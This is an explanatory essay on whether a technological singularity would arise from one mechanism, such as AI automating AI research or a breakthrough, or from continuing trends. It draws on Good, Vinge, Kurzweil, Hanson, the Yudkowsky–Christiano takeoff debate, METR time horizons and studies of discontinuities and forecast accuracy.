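# Would a technological singularity come from one specific mechanism or from continuing trends?

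## What is meant by a singularity, and how the idea arose

A technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which technological progress becomes so fast that past experience no longer helps people predict what comes next. Most people who expect one think artificial intelligence (AI) will cause it, but they disagree about how. Some extrapolate long-run trends in progress to estimate a date. Others expect one specific cause, such as a technical idea that nobody has had yet or AI systems that take over AI research.

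Writers use the word "singularity" in several senses. In mathematics, it is a point where a curve goes to infinity in finite time. Futurists borrowed the word for a date beyond which people today cannot predict what will happen. Many also use it for runaway machine intelligence, more exactly called an intelligence explosion, in which AI progress accelerates rapidly because AI systems are improving AI systems. One of these can happen without the others. Forecasting can fail without any quantity heading for infinity, and an intelligence explosion could run for some time and then level off at a physical limit.

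AISafety.info, an introductory site on AI risk, warns that different people have used "singularity" and related terms at different times with overlapping meanings. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) treat "intelligence explosion" and "technological singularity" as two names for one chain of events, in which human-level AI leads fairly rapidly to systems far more capable than humanity as a whole. In July 2026 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said the world was now in the singularity. Whether he was right depends almost entirely on which sense he meant.

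### From von Neumann to Vinge

The mathematician John von Neumann brought the word "singularity" into this discussion. His colleague Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation with him about how technology was progressing ever faster and seemed to be nearing "some essential singularity" in human history. Vernor Vinge (1993) quotes this recollection in *The Coming Technological Singularity* and adds that von Neumann apparently still meant ordinary progress, not progress driven by superhuman minds.

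The British mathematician I. J. Good proposed a mechanism in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1966), a book chapter that many later works date to 1965. He began from the claim that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. In the passage that Vinge reprints, Good defined such a machine as one that far outdoes even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, it could design better machines than people can, and Good called the result an intelligence explosion. He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it stayed docile enough to tell them how to control it. He thought it more probable than not that someone would build one in the twentieth century.

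Nobody built such a machine in the twentieth century, but Good's argument doesn't depend on the date. It does have a gap, because it shows that each machine could design a better one but not how much better. Suppose the first redesign raises ability by 50%, the next by 25%, the one after by 12.5%, and so on. The improvements never stop, yet ability never passes 2.4 times its starting level. An explosion requires gains that shrink more slowly, if at all, and Good's definition doesn't guarantee them.

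Vinge, a mathematician who also wrote science fiction, treated superhuman intelligence as the essence of the singularity. He listed four routes to it: computers that become superhumanly intelligent, large networks that do so together with their users, very close links between computers and people, and biological improvement of the human brain. He argued that progress would speed up once minds greater than ours drove it, and that this progress would include creating still greater minds on a still shorter time scale. He compared this to the advantage people have over natural selection, which has to try everything out in the world. People can run "what if" experiments in their heads and solve many problems thousands of times faster. Superhuman minds would have a similar advantage over us, and Vinge wrote that at that point "our models must be discarded".

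Vinge explained the singularity by a cause, but he based its date on a trend. Computer hardware had improved steadily for decades, and three of his four routes to greater-than-human intelligence depended largely on hardware. Mainly for that reason, he expected such intelligence within thirty years, and said he would be surprised if it arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He also described how it might fail to happen. If the brain turned out to compute far more than most people supposed, hardware improvement would begin to level off in the early 2000s, because engineers could not automate the increasingly complex design work needed to sustain it. In that scenario, the hardware trend depends on automating research.

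### Three schools that disagree

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) complained that people were conflating several distinct ideas under the word "singularity". He distinguished three schools and identified a core claim and a strong claim for each.

He called one school "accelerating change" and listed among its advocates the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who projects exponential trends in information technology. Its core claim is that technological change feeds on itself, so people who expect the coming decades to bring only as much change as past ones will underestimate it. In the strong version, change follows smooth curves, typically exponential, so forecasters can predict fairly precisely when new technologies, including AI, will arrive.

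Vinge stands for the event horizon school. Human brains have produced all progress so far, and technology will soon improve on them, which makes the future different in kind. The strong claim is that nobody can predict what a smarter mind will do without being at least as smart. To know where Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, would move, you would have to play at Deep Blue's level. Hence the future after superhuman AI is absolutely unpredictable. (The chess example supports less than this. A spectator who cannot foresee a single move may still forecast who will win.)

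Yudkowsky placed himself with Good in the intelligence explosion school. In this view, intelligence produces technology, so technology that improves intelligence creates a feedback loop. In the strong version of the claim, the loop works like a nuclear chain reaction, with each improvement triggering, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size. Progress then moves at the speed of transistors instead of neurons and surges to superintelligence before it reaches physical limits.

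Yudkowsky held that the core claims support one another, while the strong claims tend to conflict. His example is a forecaster who extends Moore's law, the steady doubling of transistors on a chip, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI to 2099. This contradicts the strong event horizon, which rules out such predictions, and the strong intelligence explosion, because the old rate of doubling reflects the pace of human engineers and faster minds would break it. Yudkowsky does not spell out the conflict between those two claims, but a confident forecast of a surge to superintelligence is itself a prediction about the far side of the event horizon. Evidence for one strong claim can therefore count against another. For example, if the old trends continued undisturbed long after machines outthought people, that would support Kurzweil's view over Good's.

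### Linear, exponential and hyperbolic growth

One equation covers the main shapes that growth can take:

dA/dt = kA^p

Here A is the level of technology, dA/dt is how fast it rises, and k sets the overall speed. The growth exponent p measures how strongly the present level feeds back into further growth. At p = 0 the level makes no difference and growth is linear. At p = 1 growth is proportional to the level, which gives exponential growth with a constant doubling time. Above 1, growth is hyperbolic: each doubling takes less time than the last, and the curve reaches infinity at a finite date. Dividing both sides by A^p and integrating from a starting level A0 gives, for p above 1,

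A(t) = [A0^(1−p) − (p−1)kt]^(−1/(p−1))

The bracket shrinks at a steady rate, and A becomes infinite when the bracket reaches zero, at

t* = 1/((p−1)kA0^(p−1))

If k = 1 per year, A0 = 1 and p = 1.5, the blow-up comes after exactly two years. The first doubling takes about seven months, the second about five and the third about three and a half, and infinitely many doublings fit into the two years. The table compares this case with the two slower shapes, for the same k and A0.

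| Growth exponent | Shape | A after 1 year | A after 1.9 years | Time per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0 | Linear | 2 | 2.9 | Twice as long each time |
| p = 1 | Exponential | 2.7 | 6.7 | Always 0.69 years |
| p = 1.5 | Hyperbolic | 4 | 400 | 0.71 of the previous one |

The date of the blow-up is very sensitive to p. With p = 1.1 the blow-up takes ten years, with p = 1.01 it takes a hundred, and with p = 1 it never happens. No real quantity becomes infinite, so something the equation leaves out, such as energy, chips or the time an experiment takes, has to slow the growth before t*.

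The equation also does not specify what causes the growth, and an intelligence explosion need not be hyperbolic. If each improvement triggers 1.1 further ones and each round takes a year, the number of improvements rises by 10% a year, which is exponential growth with no blow-up date. A blow-up date requires the rounds to become shorter as well, as Vinge assumed they would. Hyperbolic growth does not require a sudden jump. AISafety.info gives the example of the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who predicts a gradual takeoff (the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it) that still ends in hyperbolic growth.

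### What goes into AI progress, and how researchers measure it

Applying this to AI requires knowing what drives the growth and what to plot as A. Four inputs matter most. Compute is the amount of calculation used to train or run an AI system. Algorithms are the methods that turn compute into ability. Data is the material systems learn from, and research labour is the work of finding better methods, which people do with growing help from AI. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, considered algorithms, compute and data as factors that might slow progress when it reviewed the AI company Anthropic.

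The NanoGPT speedrun, a small public contest, shows how one input can be exchanged for another. Volunteers compete to train a language model as fast as possible on standardised hardware. Since May 2024 they have cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two, in 82 recorded steps that average roughly 4% each. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports METR's estimate that each 1% of extra speed took about 16 hours of human work, though METR stresses that this figure is very uncertain. Contributors told METR that they spent most of their time on ideas that failed.

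Two measures of ability itself dominate the debate. One is METR's time horizon, the length of task that an AI system completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%, where length is the time a skilled human needs. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR pays professionals to attempt more than a hundred tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and for most tasks it takes the geometric mean of their successful times as the task's length. An AI system then attempts each task six times. After checking the runs for cheating, METR fits an S-shaped logistic curve relating the chance of success to task length, and finds the length at which the curve crosses 50%. The system usually finishes several times faster than a person would, so a two-hour horizon does not mean that it works for two hours.

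*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) puts the horizon at roughly 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, four minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023, and 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks, so METR could not determine its upper limit, and the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. In May 2026 METR labelled all measurements above 16 hours unreliable. Its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer tasks. The newest value is second-hand. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites the news outlet The Information as reporting that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra manages tasks of about one human working week and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months, a rate equivalent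 to tenfold growth in a year.

The measure has well-known weaknesses. Gary Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that a 50% success rate is a low bar and that the tasks cover only software. Nathan Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, calls the tasks contrived and the sample of human testers small and biased. METR itself concedes that its tasks are cleaner than real work, and its November update included some tasks that require judgment. METR asked AI systems to design new evaluations, but its staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

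Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares the benchmark with data from inside AI companies. On real internal tasks, AI systems succeed 80% of the time when the tasks are about 16 minutes long at OpenAI, after Naam's upward adjustment, and about nine minutes long at Google. Benchmark-based estimates are 33 and 41 times as long. Part of the gap arises because METR's testers come to each task without context, while an expert in the field may work up to ten times faster. Even a tenfold adjustment leaves a factor of three or four. A constant gap would lower the curve without changing its shape, but Naam reports that the OpenAI figure also grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied, which is a more serious objection to extrapolating.

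The other measure is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), in which the research institute Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into a single score for each model. Epoch AI sets the scale by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5, so only differences between scores are meaningful. In its data of 1 September 2026, which do not yet include GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5 leads with 162.5 (90% interval 159.3 to 165.8). The best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared (language models trained, largely by reinforcement learning, to work through intermediate steps before they answer). At that rate, the interval spans almost half a year of progress, so small differences between leading models mean little. Like its benchmarks, the index is also biased towards questions with checkable answers.

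The ECI rises in a straight line, but METR found that an exponential fitted the time horizon of models released up to March 2025 much better than a linear or hyperbolic curve. These results are compatible. By a rule of thumb that Naam reports, about five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon, so a rise of 14 points a year means a doubling about every four months. The growth exponent therefore depends on which measure one chooses as A, and a straight line on one chart is not evidence against explosive growth on another. METR also warns that its own curve could later flatten, because the early part of a logistic curve looks just like an exponential.

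Neither chart shows why its line rises. A forecaster who trusts the trend can extend it without knowing the cause, but Good's argument hardly depends on the trend, because a machine that designs better machines would change it anyway. Vinge used both kinds of reasoning, as many forecasters still do, which leaves open whether the case for a singularity rests on the trend or on the mechanism.

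## Trend, breakthrough and feedback loop: what each term claims

Extrapolating a trend is a way of forecasting and causes nothing, so a trend and a mechanism do not compete as two causes would. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* quotes a comment in which the essayist Gwern says that an appeal to trendlines amounts to "the trend continued because the trend continued".

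A forecaster who extends METR's time-horizon curve for another two years can agree with one who expects AI systems to take over AI research, because automated research could be what keeps the curve rising. They disagree if the first forecaster also claims that the curve rises because many inputs keep growing steadily and none matters much more than the rest, which conflicts with the view that a singularity would come from one specific mechanism.

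### Three accounts of the cause

On the trend account, acceleration comes from steady growth in many inputs and many small improvements, so past curves are a good guide to the future. Suppose that compute, research labour and the quality of algorithms each grow by 30% a year, and that ability is proportional to their product. Ability then grows by about 120% a year and gains more in absolute terms every year, but its doubling time stays at a little under eleven months. The doubling time shortens only if the inputs grow faster, for example because better technology brings in money that pays for more research. That is also a feedback loop, but it runs through the whole economy and through human researchers.

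On the breakthrough account, takeoff requires one or a few new technical ideas, and earlier trends are a poor guide to what happens after them. Yudkowsky argues this way when he says that the Wright brothers built the first aeroplane that could fly at all, rather than giving the last failed one four times the wingspan.

In the feedback account, takeoff comes from AI doing AI research. Takeoff can begin without any single new idea, because a long run of ordinary improvements may be enough to make AI systems good researchers. Past trends may then predict progress reliably until that point but become misleading afterward.

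These accounts can overlap. A new idea might finally enable AI systems to do research, in which case a breakthrough would start the takeoff and the feedback loop would supply most of the growth. The line between trend and feedback is also blurry. Christiano regards AI as just another, faster step in growth that is already hyperbolic, and Astral Codex Ten takes him to mean that the loop had already started with Codex, an early OpenAI tool for programmers. One way to separate the two accounts is to imagine that AI systems contributed nothing to research from now on, while the supply of chips, money and human researchers kept growing as before. The trend account is right if the acceleration would still happen, and the feedback account is right if it would mostly disappear.

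### Cause, shape and speed

People often conflate three questions: what causes the acceleration, whether it is smooth, and how fast it happens. In the best-known scenario, AI improves itself, and the change is sudden and happens within days. But any one of these answers can change without changing the others. In 2008 the economist Robin Hanson debated Yudkowsky on the subject, and Christiano later took over the gradualist side. The table compares their forecasts with two other cases.

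| Case | Cause | Curve | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hanson's forecast | Many inventions, each opening the way to others | Smooth | Decades |
| Christiano's forecast | AI improving AI, on top of existing growth | Smooth | Output doubles within four years, later within one |
| Yudkowsky's forecast | AI improving AI, helped by more compute | Abrupt | Hours to a few years |
| A key algorithm that already exists but needs more hardware | One idea | Probably smooth | As fast as hardware grows |
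| Chess programs in 2008 | A new program and faster computers | Jump | Normal pace over the longer run |

Christiano and Yudkowsky largely agree on what would cause a takeoff but disagree about the shape of the growth curve. Christiano forecasts that world output will double over a complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. Output now grows by just under 3% a year, which doubles it about every 25 years. Doubling in four years requires growth of 19% a year, and doubling in one year requires 100%, so even his "slow" takeoff would be faster than anything in economic history.

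AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* distinguishes the shape of progress from its speed in the same way. (AI Impacts is a research project on the future of AI. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means roughly human-level ability across most tasks.) Each step in a feedback loop is only a little faster than the last, so the loop is not strictly a discontinuity. But if the growth rate rose quickly enough, people living through it would hardly notice the difference between the two.

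A single idea need not produce a sudden jump. AI Impacts considers the possibility that intelligence rests on one simple algorithm. Discovering it might bring a sudden leap. But researchers may already have it, perhaps in the form of deep learning, in which case they would only need to gather enough hardware to run it, and hardware usually accumulates gradually.

### Measuring a jump in years

A discontinuity is an advance well above what past progress predicted, and its size is the number of years that the same progress would have taken at the earlier rate. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* explains the calculation. For each new data point, researchers estimate the earlier trend, work out how many years of it the new progress represents, and subtract the years that really passed. For a linear trend:

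size of jump = (new value − last value) / earlier gain per year − years elapsed

In AI Impacts' example, a metric stands at 600 and has been rising by two units a year. Five years later, a new development takes it to 800. At the earlier rate, that 200-unit rise would have taken 100 years, so the discontinuity is 95 years. AI Impacts calls a jump of at least ten years "substantial" and one of at least a hundred years "large". Its survey of past technologies, *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), found ten events that clearly passed the hundred-year mark, along with 53 smaller or less certain ones.

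The formula's result depends partly on judgment, because someone has to choose the metric, the period and the shape of the earlier trend. Suppose the metric in the example had climbed from 500 to 600 over the previous fifty years. If the earlier trend is a straight line, it rises two units a year and the jump is 95 years. If it is an exponential, it grows 0.37% a year and the jump is 74 years. The researchers also have to decide when a jump has become a new trend, and they wait for two fast points in a row. This rule separates a level jump, a one-time gain after which the old rate resumes, from a slope change, a lasting change in the rate.

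The project's standard example is chess programs. The Swedish Chess Computer Association used to rank them by having them play thousands of games against one another and rating them in Elo points, a scale on which the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often the stronger one wins. At the end of 2007 the best program had 2,935 points. A year later a new leader, Deep Rybka 3, had 3,238.

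AI Impacts at first dated this jump to 2007 and put it at a bit over five years of progress. Its later *Historic trends in chess AI* dates the jump to 2008 and puts it at four years. The data can support either size, depending on when the trend starts. From 1984 to 2007 the top rating rose by 57 points a year, so a gain of 303 points represents 5.3 years of progress, or 4.3 after subtracting the year that passed. If the trend starts in 1985, the rate is 50 points a year and the jump is five years by the same calculation. Either way, the jump is well short of the ten-year threshold, and it stands out mainly because progress in chess was otherwise so regular.

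Part of the jump came from faster computers. Grace (2013), in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, found that the association had introduced Deep Rybka 3 and much faster test computers at the same time. The new computers raised the average program's rating by 120 points, which leaves about 180 for the software. The software gain seems to be real, because two other rating lists jumped at about the same time without a change of hardware.

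Then the ratings stalled. At the end of 2013 the top rating was 3,241 points, almost the same as the 3,235 it would have reached by rising 50 points a year for six years from 2007. Over the next six years it rose by 48 points a year, close to the old pace. The 2008 jump therefore made several years of gains arrive early without raising the long-run trend, and a chart with one point every six years would not show it.

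### How the metric and the time scale change the picture

The industrial revolution is a much larger case of the same ambiguity. On a chart that covers ten thousand years, the two centuries after 1700 take up 2% of the width, and output seems to shoot straight up. But Astral Codex Ten reproduces a graph of British output and describes it as just a "nice smooth exponential curve".

Economic historians disagree with both pictures. Crafts and Mills (2016), in *Six Centuries of British Economic Growth*, analysed annual estimates from 1270 to 1913 and found that they follow a segmented trend, a line whose slope changes at certain dates. Trend growth of output per person was zero before the 1660s, then accelerated twice, once before the industrial revolution and once after it. A true exponential would have had one growth rate throughout, so the record does not fit one, but no single year stands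 out as a leap either. The first acceleration came too early for steam-powered factories to have caused it.

When the acceleration shows up depends on what one measures. *The Quest for the Industrial Revolution* cites Nicholas Crafts's 1985 estimates that Britain's total national product grew by 0.69% a year from 1700 to 1760 and by 1.32% a year from 1780 to 1801. In the same estimates, growth in output per head barely changed, from 0.31% to 0.35% a year, because the population was also growing faster. *When Did Growth Begin?* (Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson, 2021) estimates that productivity in England rose by 2% per decade from 1600 to 1800 and by 5% per decade from 1810 to 1860, which puts the change a generation later than the figures for total output do.

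The same problem is worse for AI, because nobody knows which metric tracks the abilities that matter. Astral Codex Ten illustrates this with an imaginary AI whose IQ triples every year. Its steps from 5 to 15 and from 66 to 200 are the same size on a logarithmic scale, but the first leads only to a paper in a minor journal, while the second makes society unrecognisable.

A real example is Penn Treebank, a test of how well a language model predicts text, where OpenAI's GPT models mostly continued the existing trend. Gwern replied that the scores alone don't reveal that a model at 0.90 will be largely useless and one at 0.80 useful. Yudkowsky called this sort of gradualism a shell game, because when surface abilities jump, the gradualist points to some other trend that stayed smooth. Christiano answered that he was happy to make gradualist predictions about jobs, revenue or any existing benchmark,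 and that anyone who rejected those measures should propose another.

Christiano's request for a metric chosen in advance is fair, because otherwise either side can later find a curve that fits its view. But Yudkowsky is right that a smooth trend gives little warning unless someone knows where on it the dangerous abilities begin. AI Impacts excluded metrics that someone could invent just to contain a jump, such as weekly seltzer deliveries from a particular shop to one researcher's street. Metrics chosen for their smoothness deserve the same suspicion.

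### What it means for one mechanism to drive a takeoff

Someone who says that one mechanism drives a takeoff may mean that the mechanism is necessary, that it is sufficient, or that it contributes most to the acceleration. Each reading needs its own test, since a mechanism can satisfy one without satisfying the others.

The breakthrough account claims that a breakthrough is necessary, meaning that without it the takeoff would not come, even if everything else went on as before. By itself this claim is weak, because many things can be necessary at once. Electricity is also necessary for a takeoff, for example, but it is not considered the mechanism.

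A mechanism is sufficient if it would produce a singularity with every other input frozen at its present level. Good argued in this way that building one ultraintelligent machine would lead to an intelligence explosion. A feedback loop that stalled without a growing supply of chips would not be sufficient, even if it were necessary. More than one mechanism might be sufficient, since there could be several routes to a singularity.

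The largest-share reading is the only one that normally picks out a single mechanism. It tests each input in turn by holding it to its old rate of growth, and picks the one whose restraint reduces the acceleration most. That input may not be the largest source of growth. Suppose compute adds 50 percentage points a year to the growth of AI ability both before and after some date, while the contribution of better methods rises from 10 points to 40. Compute is still the larger source of growth, but better methods account for all of the acceleration.

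Each cause's share of progress is also uncertain when one cause works better combined with another. *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* proposes two matches between an old chess engine and a new one. The first runs the old engine on its own hardware and measures how little computing the new engine needs to win. The second runs the new engine on its own hardware and measures how much computing the old engine needs to compete. In a hypothetical result, the new engine wins with 1% of the old hardware's computing, so the software improvement is worth a factor of 100. But the old engine needs 10,000 times the new hardware's computing to compete, so the same improvement is worth a factor of 10,000.

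If computers became a thousand times faster between the two engines, then hardware contributed more than software judging by the match on old machines, but less judging by the match on new ones. Both matches are valid. Programmers wrote the new engine for big computers, so its advantage is larger on them, and the total gain can't be divided into fixed shares for hardware and software.

Moore's law is a hard case because its smooth curve combines many inventions. Gwern describes progress as a stack of S-shaped curves. Each technique improves slowly, then quickly, then runs out, and the overall trend continues only if another takes over in time. For example, if a technique provides eight doublings at a year and a half each, it lasts twelve years, and a sixty-year trend needs five such techniques in a row. Each of the five was necessary, because without it or a substitute the trend would have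 stalled. But none was close to sufficient, because each produced only a fifth of the doublings.

Progress can therefore look smooth even when it depends heavily on new ideas. Gwern gives the example of Go programs that relied purely on Monte Carlo tree search, which chooses moves by simulating many possible continuations. These programs had stopped improving much, and in 2021 they still could not approach human champions. A line through their ratings can also pass through AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the best human players, but the line continued only because AlphaGo added something new.

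Yudkowsky's objection to extending Moore's law past smarter-than-human AI is a version of the sufficiency test, because he changes a single input, the speed of thought. He imagines chip designers who think a million times faster than people. If thinking were the only limit, transistor density would double in about 47 seconds instead of a year and a half. In practice, factories and experiments would soon become the limit.

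### A threshold without a new idea

A nuclear pile is a stack of uranium and other materials in which each atom that splits releases neutrons, which may split more atoms. The multiplication factor k is the average number of new splits that each split causes, and it rises gradually as the builders add fuel. When k is below 1, every chain dies out, and a single split leads on average to 1/(1 − k) splits in total, counting itself, which is 10 at k = 0.9, 100 at 0.99 and 1,000 at 0.999. When k is above 1, the chain grows until something stops it.

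Yudkowsky uses this example against Christiano's argument that AI which is mediocre at improving itself will come before AI which is great at it. He accepts that order but denies that it makes the transition gentle, because between 0.999 and 1.001 there is "a very huge gap in output behavior". He is right about the size of the gap over enough generations. After 10,000 generations, a population of neutrons with k = 0.999 shrinks to about one part in 22,000, while one with k = 1.001 grows about 22,000-fold.

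The builders push k past 1 by adding one more portion of fuel, which takes no new idea. That portion contributes no more than any earlier one, but with the fuel already in the pile it is enough to start a self-sustaining reaction. Gradual accumulation brings the pile to the threshold, and feedback produces the growth beyond it. In the purest form of the feedback account, AI follows the same pattern. Many small improvements raise AI systems to the point where their own research sustains itself, and neither the trend account nor the breakthrough account describes what happens next.

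The pile is weaker support for Yudkowsky on smoothness and speed. Just above the threshold, at k = 1.001, the population takes 693 generations to double, so it grows gradually. Builders who take measurements also get a warning, because the chains lengthen as k approaches 1. The reaction's speed then depends on how long a generation lasts. If a generation lasts a thousandth of a second, 693 generations take 0.7 seconds. If it is a month-long round of AI research, they take 58 years. With k = 1.1 and the same monthly rounds, the population doubles in about seven months.

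Astral Codex Ten doubts that the comparison with a nuclear chain reaction fits AI, arguing that AI has no equivalent of lost neutrons, so any AI that could consistently improve itself would already be past the threshold. It asks instead whether each breakthrough takes longer than the last, because researchers have used up the easy ones, or less time, because the researcher has become smarter. But the growing difficulty of research can have the same effect as losing neutrons. If each improvement makes further ones so much harder that it leads, on average, to less than one of similar size, the chain dies out, as it does in a pile with too little fuel.

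## The argument from long-run trends

According to the trend account, technological progress has followed regular curves, which continued when engineers replaced the underlying technology. If so, forecasters can extend the curves without knowing which inventions will come next. On this view, someone who plotted the speed of vacuum-tube computers in 1955 could have forecast the speed of computers in 1985 without foreseeing the microprocessor.

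The argument so far supports a forecast of more progress but not of a singularity, because a curve can rise by the same percentage every year without any break with past experience. Forecasting a singularity requires a further claim, either that the growth rate itself keeps rising or that the curve will cross some level, such as the ability of a human researcher, after which the past is no longer a guide. The best-known trend forecasts differ in which of these claims they rely on.

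### Kurzweil's stacked S-curves

Kurzweil (2001) argues in *The Law of Accelerating Returns* that technological progress speeds up further progress in two ways. Each generation of tools helps people build the next, which produces exponential growth. Successful technologies also attract more money and effort, so the growth rate itself rises.

Kurzweil's main evidence is a chart of 49 calculators and computers across the twentieth century, which shows how many calculations per second $1,000 bought. On its logarithmic scale, steady exponential growth would appear as a straight line, but the points curve upwards. Computing power per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years until 1966, and every year by the time he was writing.

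The machines on the chart use five technologies: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. Each technology followed an S-curve, and engineers moved to the next as the old one approached its limit. Kurzweil expected Moore's law to end by 2019 at the latest, but he did not lower his forecast on that account, since he expected three-dimensional chips to take over.

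He also offers a small mathematical model. Let W be the world's knowledge of how to build computers, and assume that computing power per dollar is proportional to W. If knowledge grows in proportion to the computing power in use, and spending on computers grows at a rate g, then

dW/dt = c e^(gt) W

which has the solution

W(t) = W0 exp[(c/g)(e^(gt) − 1)]

This is a double exponential, in which the growth rate itself grows exponentially. (The solution Kurzweil prints reduces to an exponential of t squared, which grows more slowly, but his assumptions lead to the formula above.) Unlike a hyperbola, a double exponential stays finite at every date. Kurzweil accepts this and says the singularity will look like a rupture only to people with present-day minds.

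His dates therefore depend on the level of computing power that the curve must reach. He estimates that the brain performs 2 × 10^16 calculations per second, based on 100 billion neurons with 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second per connection. On his curve, $1,000 buys that much computing power in about 2023. The estimate need not be accurate, since an error by a factor of 100 moves the date by only about six years.

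However, Kurzweil also says that enough hardware is necessary but not sufficient, because a computer as fast as a brain still needs the right software. He expected researchers to get that software mainly by scanning brains and copying their design. His forecast of a singularity therefore depends on an advance that his best data, which track hardware, do not cover.

The data are weaker still for his broader claim that the overall pace of technological change doubles every decade. At that pace, the twenty-first century would see about 20,000 years of progress, measured at the rate of the year 2000. Unlike calculations per second, which can be counted, the list of major changes from the first cells to the World Wide Web depends on what its compiler considers major.

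### Hanson's growth modes

*Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson, 1998) applies the same kind of reasoning to the whole economy. It uses 54 estimates of world output that go back two million years. No one recorded output for most of that time, so those figures come from population estimates.

A single hyperbola fits these data badly, with an average error of 10%, and it reaches infinity in 2004. A combination of three exponentials has an average error of 1.7%. Hanson interprets each exponential as a growth mode, a way of running the economy with its own steady growth rate.

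| Mode | Doubling time of output | Began to dominate | Speed-up over the previous mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC | About 150 times, compared with the growth of animal brains |
| Farming | 909 years | About 4900 BC | About 250 times |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 | About 140 times |

If another mode arrives and speeds growth up by one of these three factors, output will double every 1.3, 2.1 or 2.3 weeks. The date of its arrival is much less certain. If the industrial mode lasts for as many doublings as an earlier mode did, the next transition comes in 2067, 2075 or 2120. If Hanson counts the growth in total output instead, two of the three dates are 1976 and 1996, which had already passed when he revised the paper in 2000. In the abstract of a later version, Hanson says only that the pattern "weakly suggests" a new mode within a century.

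Hanson tested his models by fitting them to the data up to 1900 and forecasting the twentieth century. World output actually grew 37-fold over that century. A sum of four exponentials predicted 35-fold growth, but his preferred three-mode model predicted only 22-fold, mainly because it delayed the full arrival of industry until about 2060.

Growth since then has also been slower than the three-mode model implies. In the model, the industrial mode overtakes the farming mode in 2020, when growth should be halfway between the two modes' rates, or about 5.5% a year. World output grows by just under 3% a year.

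Hanson's history is also a problem for anyone extending a smooth curve. A forecaster in 1700 with perfect data on the farming economy would have missed the industrial revolution. Hanson extends the pattern of breaks instead, but he has at most three breaks to learn from. He suggests that a new mode may become possible only when the economy reaches a certain size, but he doesn't claim to know which invention would start it. *A note on historical economic growth* points out that the rapid growth of the past two centuries could come from a new mode or from continuous acceleration.

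### Christiano's reason to expect smoothness

Kurzweil and Hanson find patterns in data, while Christiano (2018), in *Takeoff speeds*, argues that progress in AI should be smooth whatever the underlying technology. A slightly worse version of something is easier to work out than the thing itself, so somebody will usually build the worse version first. A slightly worse version of an extremely capable AI would still transform the economy, with growth almost as fast as under the better one, so the better one would arrive in a world that had already changed.

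This is the reasoning behind his forecast that output will double over four years before it doubles in one. Astral Codex Ten adds that by the same logic an eight-year doubling should come before a two-year one.

The argument depends on two conditions that do not always hold. Many people have to be working on the problem, or the first to solve it may skip the intermediate versions. The intermediate versions also have to be useful. An aeroplane that can fly only nine-tenths of the way across the Atlantic is useless for crossing it, so the first one with enough range can outdo ships by a wide margin. Yudkowsky thinks general intelligence is closer to this case. The large sums that companies now spend on AI help meet the first condition but have little effect on the second.

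Christiano's premise would hold whether the worse version came five years or five weeks before the better one. So to get a four-year doubling, he also has to assume that companies can build and deploy the worse version widely before anyone improves on it.

### How accurate trend forecasts have been

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, tested the method on a large scale. They started with cost records for 66 technologies, including transistors, solar panels, plastics, beer and DNA sequencing, and kept the 53 whose costs had fallen by a statistically significant amount. For each past date, they used only the previous six years of data to calculate the average yearly change in the logarithm of cost, and assumed that it would continue. This gave them 6,391 forecasts, up to 20 years ahead, to compare with the actual costs.

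They treat cost as a random walk with drift. Every year it falls by the average amount plus or minus a random shock, and the shocks accumulate instead of cancelling out. If a forecaster uses m past changes to look τ years ahead, the expected squared error, in units of the yearly variance, is

(m − 1)/(m − 3) × (τ + τ²/m)

The term τ comes from future shocks, and τ²/m comes from misjudging the average rate. The second term is larger when the forecast covers more years than the data. With five past changes, the typical error is 1.5 times the yearly noise after one year and 14 times after twenty. The real squared errors were about twice as large as this formula predicts, because a year of unusually fast progress tends to be followed by another. With this correction, if a technology's yearly noise is 10%, a 20-year forecast from five past changes will typically miss by a factor of about seven.

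Longer records improve trend forecasts a lot. Farmer and Lafond used 33 yearly changes to forecast the price of solar modules, without needing to know how manufacturers would reduce it. The price had been falling by about 10% a year and stood at $0.82 per watt in 2013. Their figures imply a median price of about $0.15 per watt in 2030, with a typical error of a factor of 2.8 either way, and about a 5% chance that the price would not fall at all.

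Expert judgment does not always do better. For several decades, forecasts of the cost of nuclear power in the United States were too low by roughly a factor of three.

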